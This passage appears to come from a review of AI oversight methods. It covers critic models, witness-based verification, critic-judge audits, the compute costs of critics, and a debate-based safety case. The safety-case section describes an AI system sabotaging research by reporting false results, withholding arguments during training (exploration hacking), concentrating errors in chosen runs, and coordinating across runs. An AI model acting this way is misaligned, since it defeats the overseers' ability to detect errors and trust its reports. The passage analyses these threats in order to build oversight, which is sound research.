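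*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) has a similar weakness. For part of the study, a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint referred to the passage with the known flaw, and no person checked its decisions. The paper recommends giving more weight to the results that don't depend on this model. Human assessors checked the scoring model in the proof benchmark described earlier and agreed with it 96.7% of the time. That is enough to compare critics whose error rates differ by tens of percentage points, but not to show that a critic's error rate is below 1%.

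The regress of checking each checker with another can end at an exact verifier, such as a proof assistant, although somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. It can also end with a person, if the question is small enough to answer directly and reliably. For example, many people who couldn't certify a 50-page proof can check whether one step follows from the step before. Checking the checker becomes manageable if the question at each level is easier than the one below. Adding more models at the top doesn't end the regress, since a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share.

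### Objections that come with evidence

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* develops this idea for problems that people can't check in full. Its method requires domains in which a wrong answer contains an error that someone can demonstrate from a short excerpt. This demonstration, the witness, could be a counterexample to a lemma or two contradictory statements. The method doesn't fit matters of taste or some claims that an object exists, when the argument doesn't show how to construct it.

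The verifier in this method can be a person or a group of models. It receives a question q, an answer a and a witness w, and has a limited budget B of time or effort. It must return one of three results: upheld, rejected or unresolved. A critique is valid if

Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld.

The definition also requires that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness. Under that condition, an upheld claim of error proves that the answer is wrong. If nobody produces a valid objection, the answer may still be wrong.

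Critics can make three kinds of claim:

- The answer contains a specific error.
- The question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete in a way that affects the answer.
- The answer leaves out so much that nobody can check it within the budget.

The last kind gives the proposer a reason to write answers that people can follow. Without it, an unreadable proof could survive because no critic could find a short witness.

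The experiments applied the method to mathematics with eight language models. The models wrote questions for one another, and a question counted only if its author's answer survived objections from every other model. When a model objected to an answer, a panel of other models voted on the objection, and human adjudicators decided whenever the panel was not unanimous. The model rankings were stable and correlated with other measures of ability. They also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators.

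However, the proof of error depends on a verifier that never upholds an invalid witness. A unanimous panel of language models doesn't meet that requirement because models often make the same mistake, as the studies of correlated errors found. The stable rankings show that the method can compare models, but they don't measure how likely a particular verdict is to be wrong.

Witnesses reduce the work of measuring false objections more than that of measuring false acceptances. Suppose a critic reviews 6,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and objects to all 300 as well as to 5% of the right ones. If each of its 585 objections takes five minutes to settle, people can find all the false ones in about 49 hours, whereas labelling every answer would take 5,000 hours. Checking the objections doesn't reveal whether the critic accepted any wrong answers. If another critic produces a valid witness against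 an accepted answer, that acceptance was false, but counting such cases gives only a minimum for the number of false acceptances.

### Comparing the critic with the judge

A developer may not need to know a critic's exact error rates to decide whether to add it to a debate. Elasky and colleagues propose auditing their two conditions before deployment. The critic and the judge each classify the same labelled answers without seeing the other's verdict, which shows whether the critic is the better classifier. Someone also reads debate transcripts to see whether the judge tested the critic's claims or just repeated them.

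Comparing verdicts can take far fewer labels than testing for rare errors. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on a quarter of the answers, and the critic is 10 percentage points more accurate than the judge. A paired comparison then needs about 200 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At 50 minutes per answer, the labelling takes about 170 hours. If the critic is only three points more accurate, the comparison needs about 2,200 answers, so it takes few labels only when the critic is clearly better.

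Elasky and colleagues describe the audit as a hypothesis that fits five pairs of models, and they have not tested it where programs can't check the answers. A critic can also get a favourable audit result and still accept many wrong answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the ARC puzzles.

### The cost of running a critic

Once a critic is in use, it adds computation to every task. The table shows the average number of tokens per task in the data-cleaning study by Parmar and colleagues. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and developers usually pay for them.

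| Proposer and critic | Task | Proposer alone | With critic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Writing a workflow | 3,281 | 14,056 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Writing a workflow | 4,043 | 18,139 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | Writing a workflow | 5,137 | 26,245 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Writing a workflow | 7,997 | 58,637 | 7.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Finding errors | 4,539 | 28,558 | 6.3 |

The extra tokens greatly improved Claude's error detection but did not improve any model's main workflow score. A developer would therefore want to know whether criticism helps on a particular task before paying for it on every request.

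Mathematical systems can use much more computation. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's workflows generate many candidate proofs for each problem and review each proof 64 times, so a single olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls. The three-round version of Huang and colleagues' method needs at most seven checks per proof. For debates on code and puzzles, Elasky and colleagues suggest leaving out the rebuttals to save computation.

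For a one-off test, expert time is likely to cost far more than computation. Running 6,000 tasks at DeepSeek R1's rate of 58,637 tokens per task would use about 352 million tokens, which would cost about $3,500 at an assumed price of $10 per million. At an assumed $50 an hour, 5,000 hours of reviewers' time would cost $250,000.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one to find out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to train a highly capable AI system. In their example, the system does AI research inside a company and might try to sabotage that research by reporting false results.

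The system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, let it run for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and receive a paper. They then reset the data centre. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the system trained to check such papers takes part in several debates about it, and the paper must pass every one. The table lists the four claims the developer would have to defend.

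| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | A proof that suitable debaters exist within realistic computing limits, and signs that more training brings little improvement | Nobody knows how to show that a model hasn't avoided strategies that would have earned more reward |
| Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | A proof that debate approximates an examination of every argument, and tests of human judges | Judges may have systematic biases, and many arguments may not be stable |
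| The error rate stays low during use | Debate about every answer and action, with regular retraining | Retraining must keep up with changes in the system and its work |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation of how many the system could commit | Small misleading statements may add up, and separate runs might coordinate |

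The gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never use a particular counterargument, so that people don't learn about it. As one test, Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping the proposer fixed and training the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that the critic was not withholding arguments.

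Under the second claim, the developer doesn't have to label the system's answers, which people may be unable to do. Instead, the developer has to show that debate reaches nearly the same result as a process that examines every argument and counterargument, with a judge deciding each branch, and that this process usually reaches the truth. Testing the judges still requires labels. Buhl and colleagues propose testing people in fields such as mathematics, where correct answers are available, but warn that the results may not carry over to other fields. Training would use a model that imitates the judges, so the developer also needs evidence that this model is accurate.

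A low average error rate is not enough to establish the fourth claim. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage requires five bad actions. The average is one bad action per run. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. If the system can concentrate its errors in certain runs, the same average allows five bad actions in 20% of runs. Buhl and colleagues therefore require runs to be isolated from one another and assume that each error does as much harm as possible.

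In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues have since tested only one narrow part of it, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on tasks with known answers. The sketch also applies only where a few errors are tolerable. If a single bad action could cause serious harm, the fourth claim fails by definition, and retraining after an error comes too late.
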